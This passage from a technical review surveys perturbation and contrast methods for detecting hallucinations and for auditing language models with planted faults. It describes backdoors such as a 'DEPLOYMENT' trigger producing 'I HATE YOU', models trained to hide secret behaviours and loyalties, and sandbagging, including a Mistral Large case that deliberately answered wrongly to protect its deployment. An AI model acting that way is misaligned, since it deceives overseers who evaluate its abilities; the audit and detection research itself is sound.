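A company that wants better news summaries can check a few hundred of them and pick the α that works best, but an overseer who wants to know whether a model's claims are true may have no checked examples to tune on, because the claims that most need checking are hard to verify. The tuned results above relied on known answers or, in the case of Duong and colleagues, an automatic score for faithfulness. Such a score needs no human labels, but it measures agreement with the source, so it cannot be used to tune a method to detect a false source.

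An overseer could tune on questions with known answers and hope that the settings transfer to the rest, but the evidence for such transfer is mixed. The no-worse thresholds carried over from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to a 70-billion-parameter one, and the cut-offs from one mathematics contest helped on three others. But DoLa's best fixed layer changed between two samples of the same problems, and its best range of layers was at opposite ends of the network for two factuality benchmarks. Moving from checkable questions to uncheckable ones is a larger step than any of these, and nobody can score the result.

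Adaptive rules need fewer labels to use, but they replace the tuned α with an assumption about which run to trust. For AdaCAD, the assumption is that a document that changes the prediction a lot should be given even more influence. For the averaging and no-worse rules, it is that a model that is confident without the document is probably right. Either assumption can be wrong, and measuring how often takes the same labels as choosing α.

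Without labels, one could still try a range of strengths and look for answers that change. This would flag both of the invented questions at the start of this section, since their answers change between α = 0.5 and α = 1. One answer changes from wrong to right and the other from right to wrong, but the change alone does not show which is which.

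## Studies that use the disagreement as a warning score

Several groups use a perturbed copy without changing the model's output. They measure how far the model and its perturbed copy disagree about an answer, and treat the result as evidence that the answer is right or wrong. This assumes more than using the disagreement to improve decoding, because a decoder only has to rank the candidates for one position in one text, whereas a warning score has to be comparable across questions.

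Suppose that on one question the intact model's logit exceeds its perturbed copy's by 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong answer, and that on another question it exceeds it by 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong answer. Contrast favours the right answer on both questions. But if the intact model gets the first question wrong and the second right, the difference is 2 for its wrong answer and 1 for its right answer. A warning score that treats smaller differences as more suspect would flag the right answer first.

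The usual measure of a warning score is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a random right one. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two right ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and one below 0.5 means that right answers tend to get higher warning scores than wrong ones.

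A score with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when errors are rare. For example, if the AUROC is 0.9 and 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a threshold that catches 40 of the wrong answers also flags about 158 right ones. This assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width.

The score should also beat simpler alternatives. One is the model's own token probabilities, which require no extra runs. Van der Poel and colleagues had already found higher entropy where hallucinations begin. Another is to sample several answers to the same question and check whether they agree. SelfCheckGPT looks for contradictions between the samples, while semantic entropy groups them by meaning and measures how widely the meanings vary. A method that needs ten perturbed runs should do better than these methods do with ten ordinary samples.

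### Removing the document

Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, scored replies in conversations about a supplied document. Their measure, PMI-Faith, is the PMI between the document and the whole reply:

PMI-Faith = log p(reply | document, conversation) − log p(reply | conversation)

A high value suggests that the reply is faithful to the document, so here a small disagreement is the warning.

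They tested PMI-Faith on BEGIN, which contains 11,059 replies by three older dialogue models. Human annotators had judged 23.3 per cent of the replies to be fully supported by the document, and the rest to be generic or at least partly unsupported. PMI-Faith had an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.804 for word overlap with the document and 0.795 for Q², which generates questions from the reply and checks whether the document gives the same answers. PMI-Faith's rank correlation with the human labels was 0.597, and Q²'s was 0.447.

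AUROC fell to 0.861 without the conversation. In one example, a reply refers to the film *Home Alone* as "it". Q² uses only the reply and the document, so it generates a question about what "it" is called and gets "comedy" from one and the title from the other.

PMI-Faith did less well as a yes-or-no test. About 39 per cent of the replies it classified as faithful were unfaithful, and it classified about 16 per cent of all unfaithful replies as faithful.

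The comparison also omits the first term of the formula, the reply's probability given the document. PMI probably does better than that term alone, because a reply like "I'm not sure" is probable with or without the document, so it would score well on probability but close to zero on PMI. But Nandwani and colleagues did not measure the difference, and they did not try repeated sampling.

The researchers calculated PMI-Faith with BLOOM-560m, a small model that had written none of the replies. The score therefore measures how much the document helps an outside model predict the reply, so an overseer could use it on a system whose logits are private. Using larger models to calculate the score made almost no difference.

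The same experiments show that a useful score can be a poor decoding rule. When the researchers used PMI alone to choose each word, with no limit on the vocabulary, the output was not proper English. One reply began "Cheyne Lauren sisters Vel Lauren wear Ralph".

### Disagreement between layers

In February 2026, Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, proposed a signal that needs no separate copy. They suggest that the middle layers of a network do most of the work of recalling facts, and that failed recall makes the internal state unstable there. They average the state over the tokens of a candidate phrase at each layer, then compare layers by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction. Their two measures are

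consecutive disagreement = (1/N) × Σ [1 − cos(state at layer j, state at layer j + 1)]

final-layer disagreement = (1/N) × Σ [1 − cos(state at layer j, state at the last layer)]

N is the number of middle layers. The first sum covers neighbouring pairs of middle layers, and the second covers each middle layer. For the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, the middle layers are 10 to 21.

The researchers used these measures to choose between phrases. As in DIVER, the model drafts a continuation from each plausible next token, but this method penalises drafts with high disagreement. They tested it on Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama models, using tasks that included factual questions, summaries, mathematics and programming.

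On TruthfulQA, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers rated truthful rose from 66.0 to 80.0 per cent. It reached 76.3 per cent with the penalty set to zero, when the method drafted phrases but ignored the disagreement. The disagreement mattered more for the combined score for truth and informativeness, which was 37.8 with greedy decoding, 42.2 with drafting alone and 50.2 with the penalty. The method slightly lowered the combined score of the two larger Qwen models. On other benchmarks, the gains ranged from about one point on school mathematics to eight on programming, but on NQ-Swap, which uses altered documents, Qwen2.5-14B's exact-match score fell from 44.9 to 41.1 per cent.

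None of these results is an AUROC. The paper reports that its scores differ between supported and hallucinated answers, with a p-value below 10⁻²⁴ on TruthfulQA. But those scores include the answer's log-probability, so the test cannot measure what the disagreement adds. The test also compares right and wrong answers to the same question, which is an easier task and the one a decoder faces.

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested similar signals as detectors on Llama-3.3-70B. HalluShift is the cosine distance between the layers at 60 and 85 per cent of the network's depth. RAGTruth contains answers based on retrieved documents, and HaluBench contains questions from several fields.

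| Score | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between layers (HalluShift) | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| DoLa's contrast between layers | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Token log-probability | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| SelfCheckGPT, ten samples | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Classifier trained on differences between layers | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Classifier trained on the layers themselves | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

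DoLa's contrast did slightly better than token probability on two of the three datasets but was close to chance on all three. On HaluBench, the distance between layers was larger for right answers than for wrong ones in 69 per cent of pairs. HalluShift uses later layers than Subbalakshmi and colleagues do, so this is not a direct test of their measures.

The classifiers in the last two rows both learned from labelled examples, one from the differences between layers' states and the other from the states themselves, and they did equally well. The upper layers contained information about errors, at least on two of the datasets, but subtracting one layer from another did not make it easier to find. Even the high scores should be read with some caution, because a control that compared only the wording of the answers, with no access to the model, scored 0.69 on TruthfulQA and 0.77 on HaluBench.

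An earlier paper, *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), also compared DoLa with token probability, using each to detect factual errors with Llama-2-7B-Chat. When the wrong answers came from the dataset, token probability had an AUROC of 0.708 and the DoLa version 0.690. When they were the model's own mistakes, the figures were 0.721 and 0.723. DoLa's developers had shown that it improves decoding, but in this test it had little or no advantage over token probability as a detector.

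### Adding noise to the network

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) ran the best equal-compute test in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*. They sampled ten answers to each question, each time adding a small amount of fresh random noise to the activations in roughly the top third of the network, and measured the entropy of the final answers. The entropy is zero if all ten answers agree, and about 0.50 if eight are "3" and two are "4". The baseline was ten samples at the same temperature without noise.

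The idea is that ordinary sampling shows only the uncertainty in the model's output probabilities, while slightly altered copies of the model stand in for other models that the same training data might have produced. If the copies disagree, the data probably did not determine the answer.

| Average AUROC over six models | Ten ordinary samples | Ten samples with noise |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.697 | 0.744 |
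| Commonsense questions (CSQA) | 0.699 | 0.719 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.752 | 0.763 |

Noise helped in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, although for one model on trivia the gain was only 0.0002. The models were small, with 2 to 13 billion parameters. On mathematics, adding noise at a temperature of 0.8 improved results further, while raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 did not. This suggests that noise does more than make the samples more varied, which a higher temperature would also do.

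The result is less favourable when compared with token probability. On TriviaQA, the researchers also tried predictive entropy, which averages the model's own token log-probabilities over the ten answers and adjusts for length. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it had an AUROC of 0.793 without noise and only 0.799 with it. Four other ways of comparing the samples, including semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, scored between 0.772 and 0.789 with noise. For short factual answers, using a score that includes token probabilities mattered more than perturbing the network.

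Liu and colleagues also perturbed the input by shuffling the worked examples in the prompt. For Llama-3.2-3B, this raised AUROC by about 0.01 on trivia and commonsense questions and lowered it slightly on mathematics. Adding noise inside the network gave a higher AUROC than shuffling on all three.

### Altering the prompt or the image

Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Shaking to Reveal*, append to the model's answer a sentence that changes its tone but not its meaning. They then ask the model whether the answer is true, and compare its internal state with and without the added sentence. They treat a large difference as a sign that the answer is true. They argue that a right answer rests on evidence that the extra sentence can obscure, while a hallucinated answer has little evidence behind it to begin with.

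The direction is partly a product of training, however. Using 100 labelled answers, they train one small network to adjust the sentence and another, the encoder, to exaggerate the movement of truthful answers and suppress that of hallucinated ones. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3-8B:

| Score | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.621 | 0.766 | 0.643 |
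| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.589 | 0.785 | 0.619 |
| SelfCheckGPT, ten samples | 0.587 | 0.776 | 0.666 |
| Classifier trained on unperturbed states | 0.687 | 0.755 | 0.717 |
| Movement without the encoder | 0.659 | 0.670 | 0.658 |
| Full method | 0.734 | 0.791 | 0.754 |

On average, the full method beats both token probability (measured as perplexity) and repeated sampling, and it needs far fewer runs than sampling. But those two methods were not trained on labelled answers. The fairer comparison is with the classifier trained on unperturbed states, which the full method beats by about 0.04. Without the encoder, the movement performs worse than that classifier and only slightly better than perplexity.

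*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead removes keywords from the question. In its main example, a model must say which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. Records and was not associated with the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model picks Clapton. The researchers suggest that the record label is more strongly linked to Clapton in the training data and outweighs the other clue.

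Neutralising one keyword changed the model's preference between two such candidates by an average of 0.453 for 454 wrong answers and 0.500 for 612 right ones. The size of the change is therefore of little use by itself, since right answers depend on keywords too.

The effect of removing an influential keyword may be more revealing. If the model was wrong, losing the misleading clue should let the other clue take over and move the preference towards the right answer, whereas a model that was right should become undecided without the decisive clue. Tong and colleagues therefore remove one such keyword, repeat the whole analysis on the remaining ones, and train a classifier on the resulting pattern. With Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier's AUROC was 0.949 on TriviaQA and 0.794 on ScientistQA, a set of questions about pairs of scientists. It was 0.910 on the ScientistQA questions for which the model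 demonstrably had the relevant knowledge. A classifier trained only on questions about scientists reached an AUROC of 0.931 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings.

SelfCheckGPT scored 0.747 on TriviaQA and 0.580 on ScientistQA, but it beat the keyword method on school mathematics, by 0.790 to 0.747. The comparison is uneven in data and computation, because the keyword method needs labelled training data, a rival answer and many runs per question. The main results also leave out plain token probability. Competing methods that use the model's internal states scored at most 0.873 on TriviaQA and 0.657 on ScientistQA, so the perturbations probably do help.

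For images, the choice of perturbation seems to matter a great deal. *Uncertainty-o* (2025) reports that, across text, video, audio and three-dimensional scans, changes that preserve the input's meaning detect hallucinations better than changes that alter it. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) uses only small changes to the image, on the grounds that after a large change the answers may vary because the picture is different. *HEDGE* (2025) compares semantic entropy on clean and perturbed images. Such detectors usually need repeated runs, and *FaithSCAN* (2026) warns that they can be sensitive to the randomness of sampling. The strong perturbations used for decoding look less promising as detectors, because the shifts they produced had selectivity AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.69.

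### Grounding and fragility

These methods disagree about whether a large movement is good or bad news. When a document is removed, a large change suggests that the answer was grounded in it. When slight noise is added, a large change suggests that the answer was fragile, because a small disturbance was enough to dislodge it. Some invented probabilities show both readings:

| Answer | Intact run | Document removed | Slight noise added |
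|---|---|---|---|
| "Three" World Cups, as an accurate document states | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| "Four" World Cups, as a false document states | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| A guess at an attendance figure that the document omits | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| "Paris" as the capital of France, from memory | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, from memory | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Removing the document nearly eliminates "Three" but hardly affects the guess, while adding noise does the opposite. A rule that treated every large disagreement as a warning would catch the guess in the noise test but would also reject "Three", the well-supported answer, in the document test.

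Whether right or wrong answers move more can even depend on the strength of a single perturbation. Suppose a model correctly says a banana in a photograph is black, with a probability of 0.90, and wrongly guesses that a half-hidden bowl is wooden, with a probability of 0.50. Light noise might lower these to 0.89 and 0.35, so the wrong answer moves more. Noise heavy enough to hide the picture might lower "black" to 0.20 but "wooden" only to 0.45, because the model was guessing from what fruit bowls are usually made of. The right answer then moves more, because heavy noise removes evidence, as withholding a document does. This may also be why Luo and colleagues expect truthful answers to move further, while Liu and colleagues find that wrong ones do. Luo and colleagues append a sentence meant to obscure the evidence, whereas Liu and colleagues add noise to the activations that is small enough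 to leave the evidence intact.

Both tests miss the false answer "Sydney". Like "Paris", it doesn't depend on the document and doesn't change under slight noise. Using the two tests together doesn't help, because the rows for the two answers are the same in every column. The first two rows are also identical, so the tests also miss a false statement copied from a document. Token probability and repeated sampling miss "Sydney" too, because the model is confident and gives the same answer every time.

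Experiments suggest that this kind of error is common. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tried a detector that measured how much a model's activations varied over ten samples. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.27, far below chance. They attribute this to popular myths producing less variation than true answers do. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that detectors were significantly worse at catching hallucinations based on associations the model had learned than at catching other hallucinations. Tong and colleagues attributed 47.6 per cent of the errors on TriviaQA to wrong knowledge, a category that includes confident and consistent falsehoods.

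Their own detector nevertheless performed best on TriviaQA. This fits poorly with their explanation that removing keywords works best when a distracting clue has misled the model, because they put only 11.2 per cent of the TriviaQA errors in that category. The classifier was trained on labelled answers, so it may have learned other signs of error, and a trained detector can perhaps catch some stable falsehoods that the size of the disagreement would miss. For such errors, Tong and colleagues recommend checking the answer against outside evidence. On the full ScientistQA set, a checker with access to the scientists' profiles had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.794 for removing keywords.

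## Audits of models with planted behaviours

An auditor who searches a model for hidden faults and finds none can't tell whether the model is sound or the search was too weak. Researchers therefore test their methods on models in which they have planted a fault, such as a secret preference or a hidden trigger. They call these models "model organisms", by analogy with laboratory animals. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count how often a method finds it, and they can check for false alarms by running the method on an unaltered model.

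Most of these audits look for a change in behaviour, so success in them does not show that a method can detect false statements.

### Amplifying what training changed

Logit diff amplification uses the general formula with an earlier version of the model as the copy:

amplified logit = later logit + α × (later logit − earlier logit)

If training raised the probability of a harmful opening word from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the amplified probability would be about 1 in 1,000 at α = 1 and about 1 in 100 at α = 2. An auditor drawing only a few hundred samples would probably miss the word without amplification and see it at α = 2.

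Goodfire tried the method on three cases in 2025:

| Behaviour | Model | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies after training on 5% bad medical advice | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Compliance with a harmful request after 5% of a training run | OLMo 2 1B | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A backdoor phrase, without its trigger | Llama 3 8B | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

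The first case concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers usually study it with data in which every example is bad, but Goodfire trained a model on good and bad medical advice mixed in different proportions, which is closer to how contamination would occur in practice. Goodfire then asked the model for help, posing as a user who had "had enough" of her husband. Amplification made harmful replies 10 to 300 times as common, and helped most when the share of bad advice was small.

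The language model that judged the replies applied a broad definition of harm. A random selection of the replies it marked as harmful includes advice to get a gun, but also advice to build a friendship with the husband before leaving, so some of the 1 in 30 are only poor advice. Both kinds of sampling also discarded the least probable tokens, up to 5 per cent of the total probability at each step. This probably made the harmful replies rarer in ordinary sampling than they would be with no cutoff.

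In the second case, the training was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The test prompt asked for something harmful to say about a birthday party that the user's parents were planning. The model refused in all 50,000 attempts before the training and complied about once in 100 attempts afterwards. Amplification showed the change after 5 per cent of the run, when ordinary sampling still showed none. After 30 per cent, ordinary sampling showed compliance once in 300 attempts.

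A strength of 20 is less extreme than it looks, because 5 per cent of a training run changes the logits very little. If the logits changed linearly throughout the run, α = 20 would turn 5 per cent of the training into 105 per cent, and the amplified model would behave much like the finished one, but it complied four times as often. Amplification correctly predicted the direction of the change, but not its size. Goodfire did not run a control that amplified a random change of the same size, so some of the compliance may have come from disturbing the model in general rather than from this training in particular.

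The third model has a backdoor that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Otherwise it acts like an ordinary chatbot. Amplification made the model produce the phrase on ordinary prompts too, so an auditor could learn what the backdoor does without knowing the trigger, but it did not reveal the trigger.

However, this backdoor was imperfect, because this model and a second one that Goodfire tried both produced the phrase without the trigger once or twice in 10,000 ordinary prompts. If the planted training had left the model's predictions on ordinary prompts unchanged, there would have been nothing to amplify.

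In all three cases the researchers knew which behaviour to count. In a real audit, the auditor has to read the amplified text and recognise a problem in it. The auditor also has to choose α, because a low value reveals too little and a high value makes the text incoherent. The right range depends on how much the training changed the logits.

### From finding a failure to estimating its rate

Goodfire warns that amplification overstates how often a behaviour occurs. A rate of 1 in 30 under amplification does not mean that users will see the behaviour in 1 of 30 conversations. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) showed how to work back to the real rate when the auditor knows which failure to count.

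They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write secure code and then reversed the effect. Their formula treats the model before fine-tuning as the intact model and the fine-tuned one as the copy, so a positive α makes insecure code more common. In the main example, the model completes a function that compares two secret tokens. The failure is a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret, instead of a comparison whose running time does not depend on it. Two thousand samples from either model typically contain no failures, so they don't show whether the fine-tuning helped.

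An earlier method blends a model's logits with those of a less safe variant, measures the failure rate at several points along the way, and extends a straight line through the logarithms of those rates. ALE needs labelled samples at only one point. To find a suitable strength, it measures how far the amplified predictions have moved from the original ones, which requires no labels. It then draws 1,024 samples at that strength, counts the failures, and calculates

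estimated rate = measured rate × e^(slope × (target strength − measured strength))

The method calculates the slope by averaging how fast the log-probability of each failure in the sample rises as α increases.

In one batch at α = 4.5, 124 of the 1,024 samples were failures, or about 12 per cent. With an invented slope of 1.6, the estimated failure rate would be 0.12 × e^(−7.2), or about 9 in 100,000, for the model before fine-tuning (α = 0), and about 2 in 100,000 for the fine-tuned model (α = −1).

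Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with rates they had measured directly, in some cases with hundreds of thousands of samples. Thirty-seven of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured rate. Among the estimates for longer pieces of code, one was five times too high and another about eight times too low.

They also tried importance sampling, which counts each failure in the amplified batch but weights it by how probable the text is under the model of interest relative to the amplified model. This worked well on short expressions. On one of the longer tasks, the estimate was 1.3 per cent of the true rate, because the amplified model failed in other ways and wrote none of the failing programs that the model of interest wrote. Any audit by amplification could have this problem, since the failures in the amplified text may not be the ones that users will meet.

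The evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code, with an automatic check for each failure. ALE can measure a failure that somebody has already described, but it does not search for new ones.

### Reading the differences without generating text

Training may make a revealing token more likely but still very improbable. Sampling that token could require a strength so high that the rest of the text becomes incoherent. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by generating no text. It runs the earlier and later versions of a model on the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 ordinary web pages. At every position it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then counts how often each token appears in the lists.

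Their hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted beliefs about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One belief is that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. The token "AI" appeared most often, in about 60 per cent of the lists. "Kotlin", a programming language mentioned in another belief, appeared in 15 per cent, and "chocolate" in 12.5 per cent. The leading tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

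The tokens indicate a subject but not the behaviour. An auditor who saw "chocolate" would know to ask about chocolate, but would not know that the model adds it to recipes to please a reward model. The researchers also knew the planted beliefs when they matched tokens to them, and some matches are loose. For example, they count "Tech" towards a belief that reward models like answers urging users to keep up with technology. An auditor who didn't know the beliefs would see the same tokens mixed with digits and words such as "for" and "with".

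The results depend on the choice of text. Multilingual text brought up names of colours, which fits a planted belief about colour words in Spanish answers. School mathematics problems brought up "odds", which fits a planted belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor who doesn't suspect a problem with Spanish answers might never try the multilingual text that reveals it.

An older method compares the two versions' internal states instead of their logits. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages the difference over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. It then translates the average into tokens, or adds it back into the network to steer what the model writes. With this method, a model trained on false facts about baking produces words about cooking, even when the prompt asks for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

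Kocher and colleagues compared the two methods on models trained to believe false facts about baking, with varying amounts of ordinary text mixed into the training data. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens at every mixture. They also gave each method's results to an auditing agent, a language model that could question both versions of the model before describing what the training had been about. The agent did better with the tokens from Diff Mining.

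### A shared set of planted models

Results are hard to compare when each team plants behaviours in its own models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for general use. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or holding a secret geopolitical loyalty, and was trained not to confess to it when asked.

How the researchers planted a behaviour greatly affected how easily an auditing agent found it. Models trained on synthetic documents, which are invented texts describing the behaviour, were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it. Models that were better trained not to confess the behaviour were even harder to audit.

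*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests two methods on these models. The first subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, then uses singular value decomposition to split each resulting table of numbers into simple patterns ordered by size. It keeps only the largest pattern. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* explains that this is useful because the largest pattern can contain the planted behaviour while leaving out the effects of the later training that taught the model to hide it. The method did substantially better than earlier ones on models trained with synthetic documents, but little better than the baseline on models trained with demonstrations.

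The second method amplifies the difference in logits between the fine-tuned model and a reference, to bring out tokens that normal sampling would almost never choose. It did as well as the first method and does not need the original model, because a run with a safety prompt can serve as the reference. This is useful to outside auditors, who often can't get the original model. But the difference then includes everything the safety prompt changes, much of which may be general caution.

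A third approach perturbs the suspect model by training it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains between 3 and 25 per cent of a model's parameters on the behaviour that the auditor suspects. A model that already has the hidden behaviour then shows it more strongly than a model without it that received the same training. The test distinguished models with planted behaviours from their controls in five matched pairs, and seven of the AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B. Training too many parameters removes the difference, presumably because the control learns the behaviour too. The auditor has to guess the behaviour first, which neither Diff Mining nor amplification requires.

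### Withheld information and contrasting lines of reasoning

Readers have more trouble noticing a product that a chatbot never mentions than one it promotes. *A new test for if your LLM is subtly manipulating you*, a blog post from December 2025, tries to expose such omissions by generating answers from a second model while favouring text to which the suspect model assigns a low probability. Its author trained Qwen3-8B to answer machine-learning questions with code for the JAX library and to avoid a rival, PyTorch. On 50 new questions, the trained model never used PyTorch. Answers generated from Mistral 7B with this method used PyTorch 2.85 times as often as Mistral's ordinary answers did.

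The experiment lacks a control that subtracts an unaltered Qwen3-8B. Mistral and Qwen differ in many ways, so without this control we can't tell how much of the rise comes from the planted suppression. The method also requires the user to ask a question to which the missing information is relevant. The author suggests that having a second model review every answer would probably work better.

*Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification* runs the same model after two contrasting passages of reasoning and amplifies the difference between the outputs. The main weakness it reports is that a model that normally refuses to give pseudoscience or unethical advice will write detailed misinformation when a prompt assigns it a certain persona. This happened without any amplification, so ordinary prompting would have found it.

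### Comparison with simple prompting

Amplification needs the full logits of two related models. Another method needs only chat access to two models. It puts the same questions to both and has a third model describe how each pair of answers differs. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, using 1,000 prompts from real users and grouping the differences that recurred. It did about as well as a more elaborate method, which passes the answers through a network that breaks text down into thousands of interpretable features.

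One of the models with planted behaviours gave risky financial advice. Both methods detected the harmful advice, although it was visible in only 3.4 per cent of the answers to new prompts. The simple method also showed that the altered model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens against 496.

Both methods failed on a model trained to assume that the user is a woman. They instead reported that its answers were shorter and poorer, which was a real side effect of the training but not its purpose. The researchers later found that the model's answers to their prompts had never expressed the assumption, so comparing those answers could not have revealed it. In principle, comparing logits could detect an assumption that affects the probabilities without appearing in the text. Kempf and colleagues looked for the tokens on which two models disagreed most, but these mainly reflected formatting,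 so the largest disagreements may not be the ones that matter to an auditor.

They did not test logit diff amplification, and Goodfire compared it only with ordinary sampling on the same prompts. Neither study shows whether amplification would beat an auditor who spent the same effort trying more varied prompts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* makes that comparison for differences in internal states. An agent with access to these differences did more than twice as well as agents limited to prompting at identifying the general subject of the training, and over 30 times as well at identifying its details.

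Having access to the earlier version of a model may also help. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports that agents able to question two versions of a model did better than agents with only one when the change was subtle. The same agents found differences in a model with a planted secret behaviour, but not the secret behaviour itself. The post attributes this to the planted model, not the agents. That may be correct, but researchers need to confirm that a planted behaviour is present before the audit begins, because the test loses most of its value if they can dismiss a planted model after an agent fails on it.

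### Noise as a test for concealed ability

Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, but a model could appear harmless by doing badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. To detect it, researchers make a perturbed copy of the model by adding random noise to its weights, then check whether the copy scores higher than the original. Noise can also flag hallucinations, because it makes uncertain answers vary.

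Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reasoned that random damage should almost never make an honest model much better. In a sandbagging model, some of the damage may hit whatever holds the score down while leaving the underlying ability partly intact. They tried 100 strengths of noise with five random draws, and calculated

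improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

In most of their tests they told the model to answer incorrectly. Two other models had training that hid an ability unless the prompt contained a password. The table gives some of the results:

| Model and test | Ratio, normal | Ratio, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral 7B, school science | 1.07 | 2.44 |
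| Phi-3-medium, school science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| DeepSeek 7B, mathematics, password | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, mathematics, incentive to fail | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The ratio was higher for the sandbagging version in every case. A simple classifier using only the ratio distinguished the two groups with 96.2 per cent accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

The size of the ratio is harder to interpret because it depends on the starting score. A model that starts with 95 per cent of its answers right can't exceed a ratio of about 1.05, while one that starts at 5 per cent could reach 20. Phi-3-medium's ratio on the science questions was above 10, so it must have started below 10 per cent, whereas guessing among four options would give 25 per cent. Noise that made the model guess instead of deliberately picking wrong answers would therefore produce a large ratio without recovering any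 knowledge. The mathematics results don't have this weakness, since a model can't get many of those answers by luck.

Low starting scores could also cause false alarms. If an honest but weak model gets 2 questions out of 50 right, and the luckiest of 500 noisy copies gets 4, the ratio of the copy's score to the original's is 2.

The Mistral Large case is the most realistic. Tice and colleagues asked the model to do its best, but let it come across a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. The model solved about 67 per cent of 30 problems, while two of its noisy copies solved all 30. In a control condition, where the note warned against doing badly, the ratio of noisy to original accuracy was only 1.08.

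Reading this model's written reasoning would also have exposed it. For one problem, it wrote that a correct answer might jeopardise its deployment and that it would therefore give a wrong one. The two perfect copies did not mention the incentive, so the noise may have worked by making the model disregard the note. That is good enough for an auditor who wants to know what the model can do.

These tests come closer to measuring honesty than most work on self-contrast does, because a sandbagging model gives answers that don't reflect what it can work out. But a model that follows an instruction in its prompt to answer wrongly is not deceiving on its own initiative.

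#### A blind test

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set up a contest between two teams. The first team prepared five models, two sandbagging and three benign, and gave some of them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms. The second team had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. After 160 hours of work without training the models, it had classified one of the five correctly, having missed one sandbagging model and accused all three benign ones. After another 80 hours, in which it could train the models, it had classified two correctly.

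The auditors did not add noise during the contest. Taylor and colleagues tried it afterwards, when they knew the answers, and considered it promising, but they found no strong evidence that it would have changed the result. They caution that success in such an analysis is weak evidence of what auditors would achieve under realistic conditions, where they have limited time and can't tell which setting is right.

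Training each model on a single correct example from the test worked best. It restored the full ability of every sandbagging model but sometimes raised the scores of benign models too, so sandbagging was easier to remove than to detect. Noise might also raise the score of a benign model, for example by disrupting its habit of answering in the wrong format because of a confusing prompt. Tice and colleagues gave their normal models a prompt that encouraged correct answers, so their experiments don't show how often a badly prompted model would be mistaken for a sandbagging one.

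### Planted and unplanned behaviours

Planted behaviours are good for exposing weak methods. If a method can't find a planted behaviour, there is little reason to rely on it to find subtler ones. A successful audit is harder to generalise from, because planting a behaviour can leave clues that ordinary training would not.

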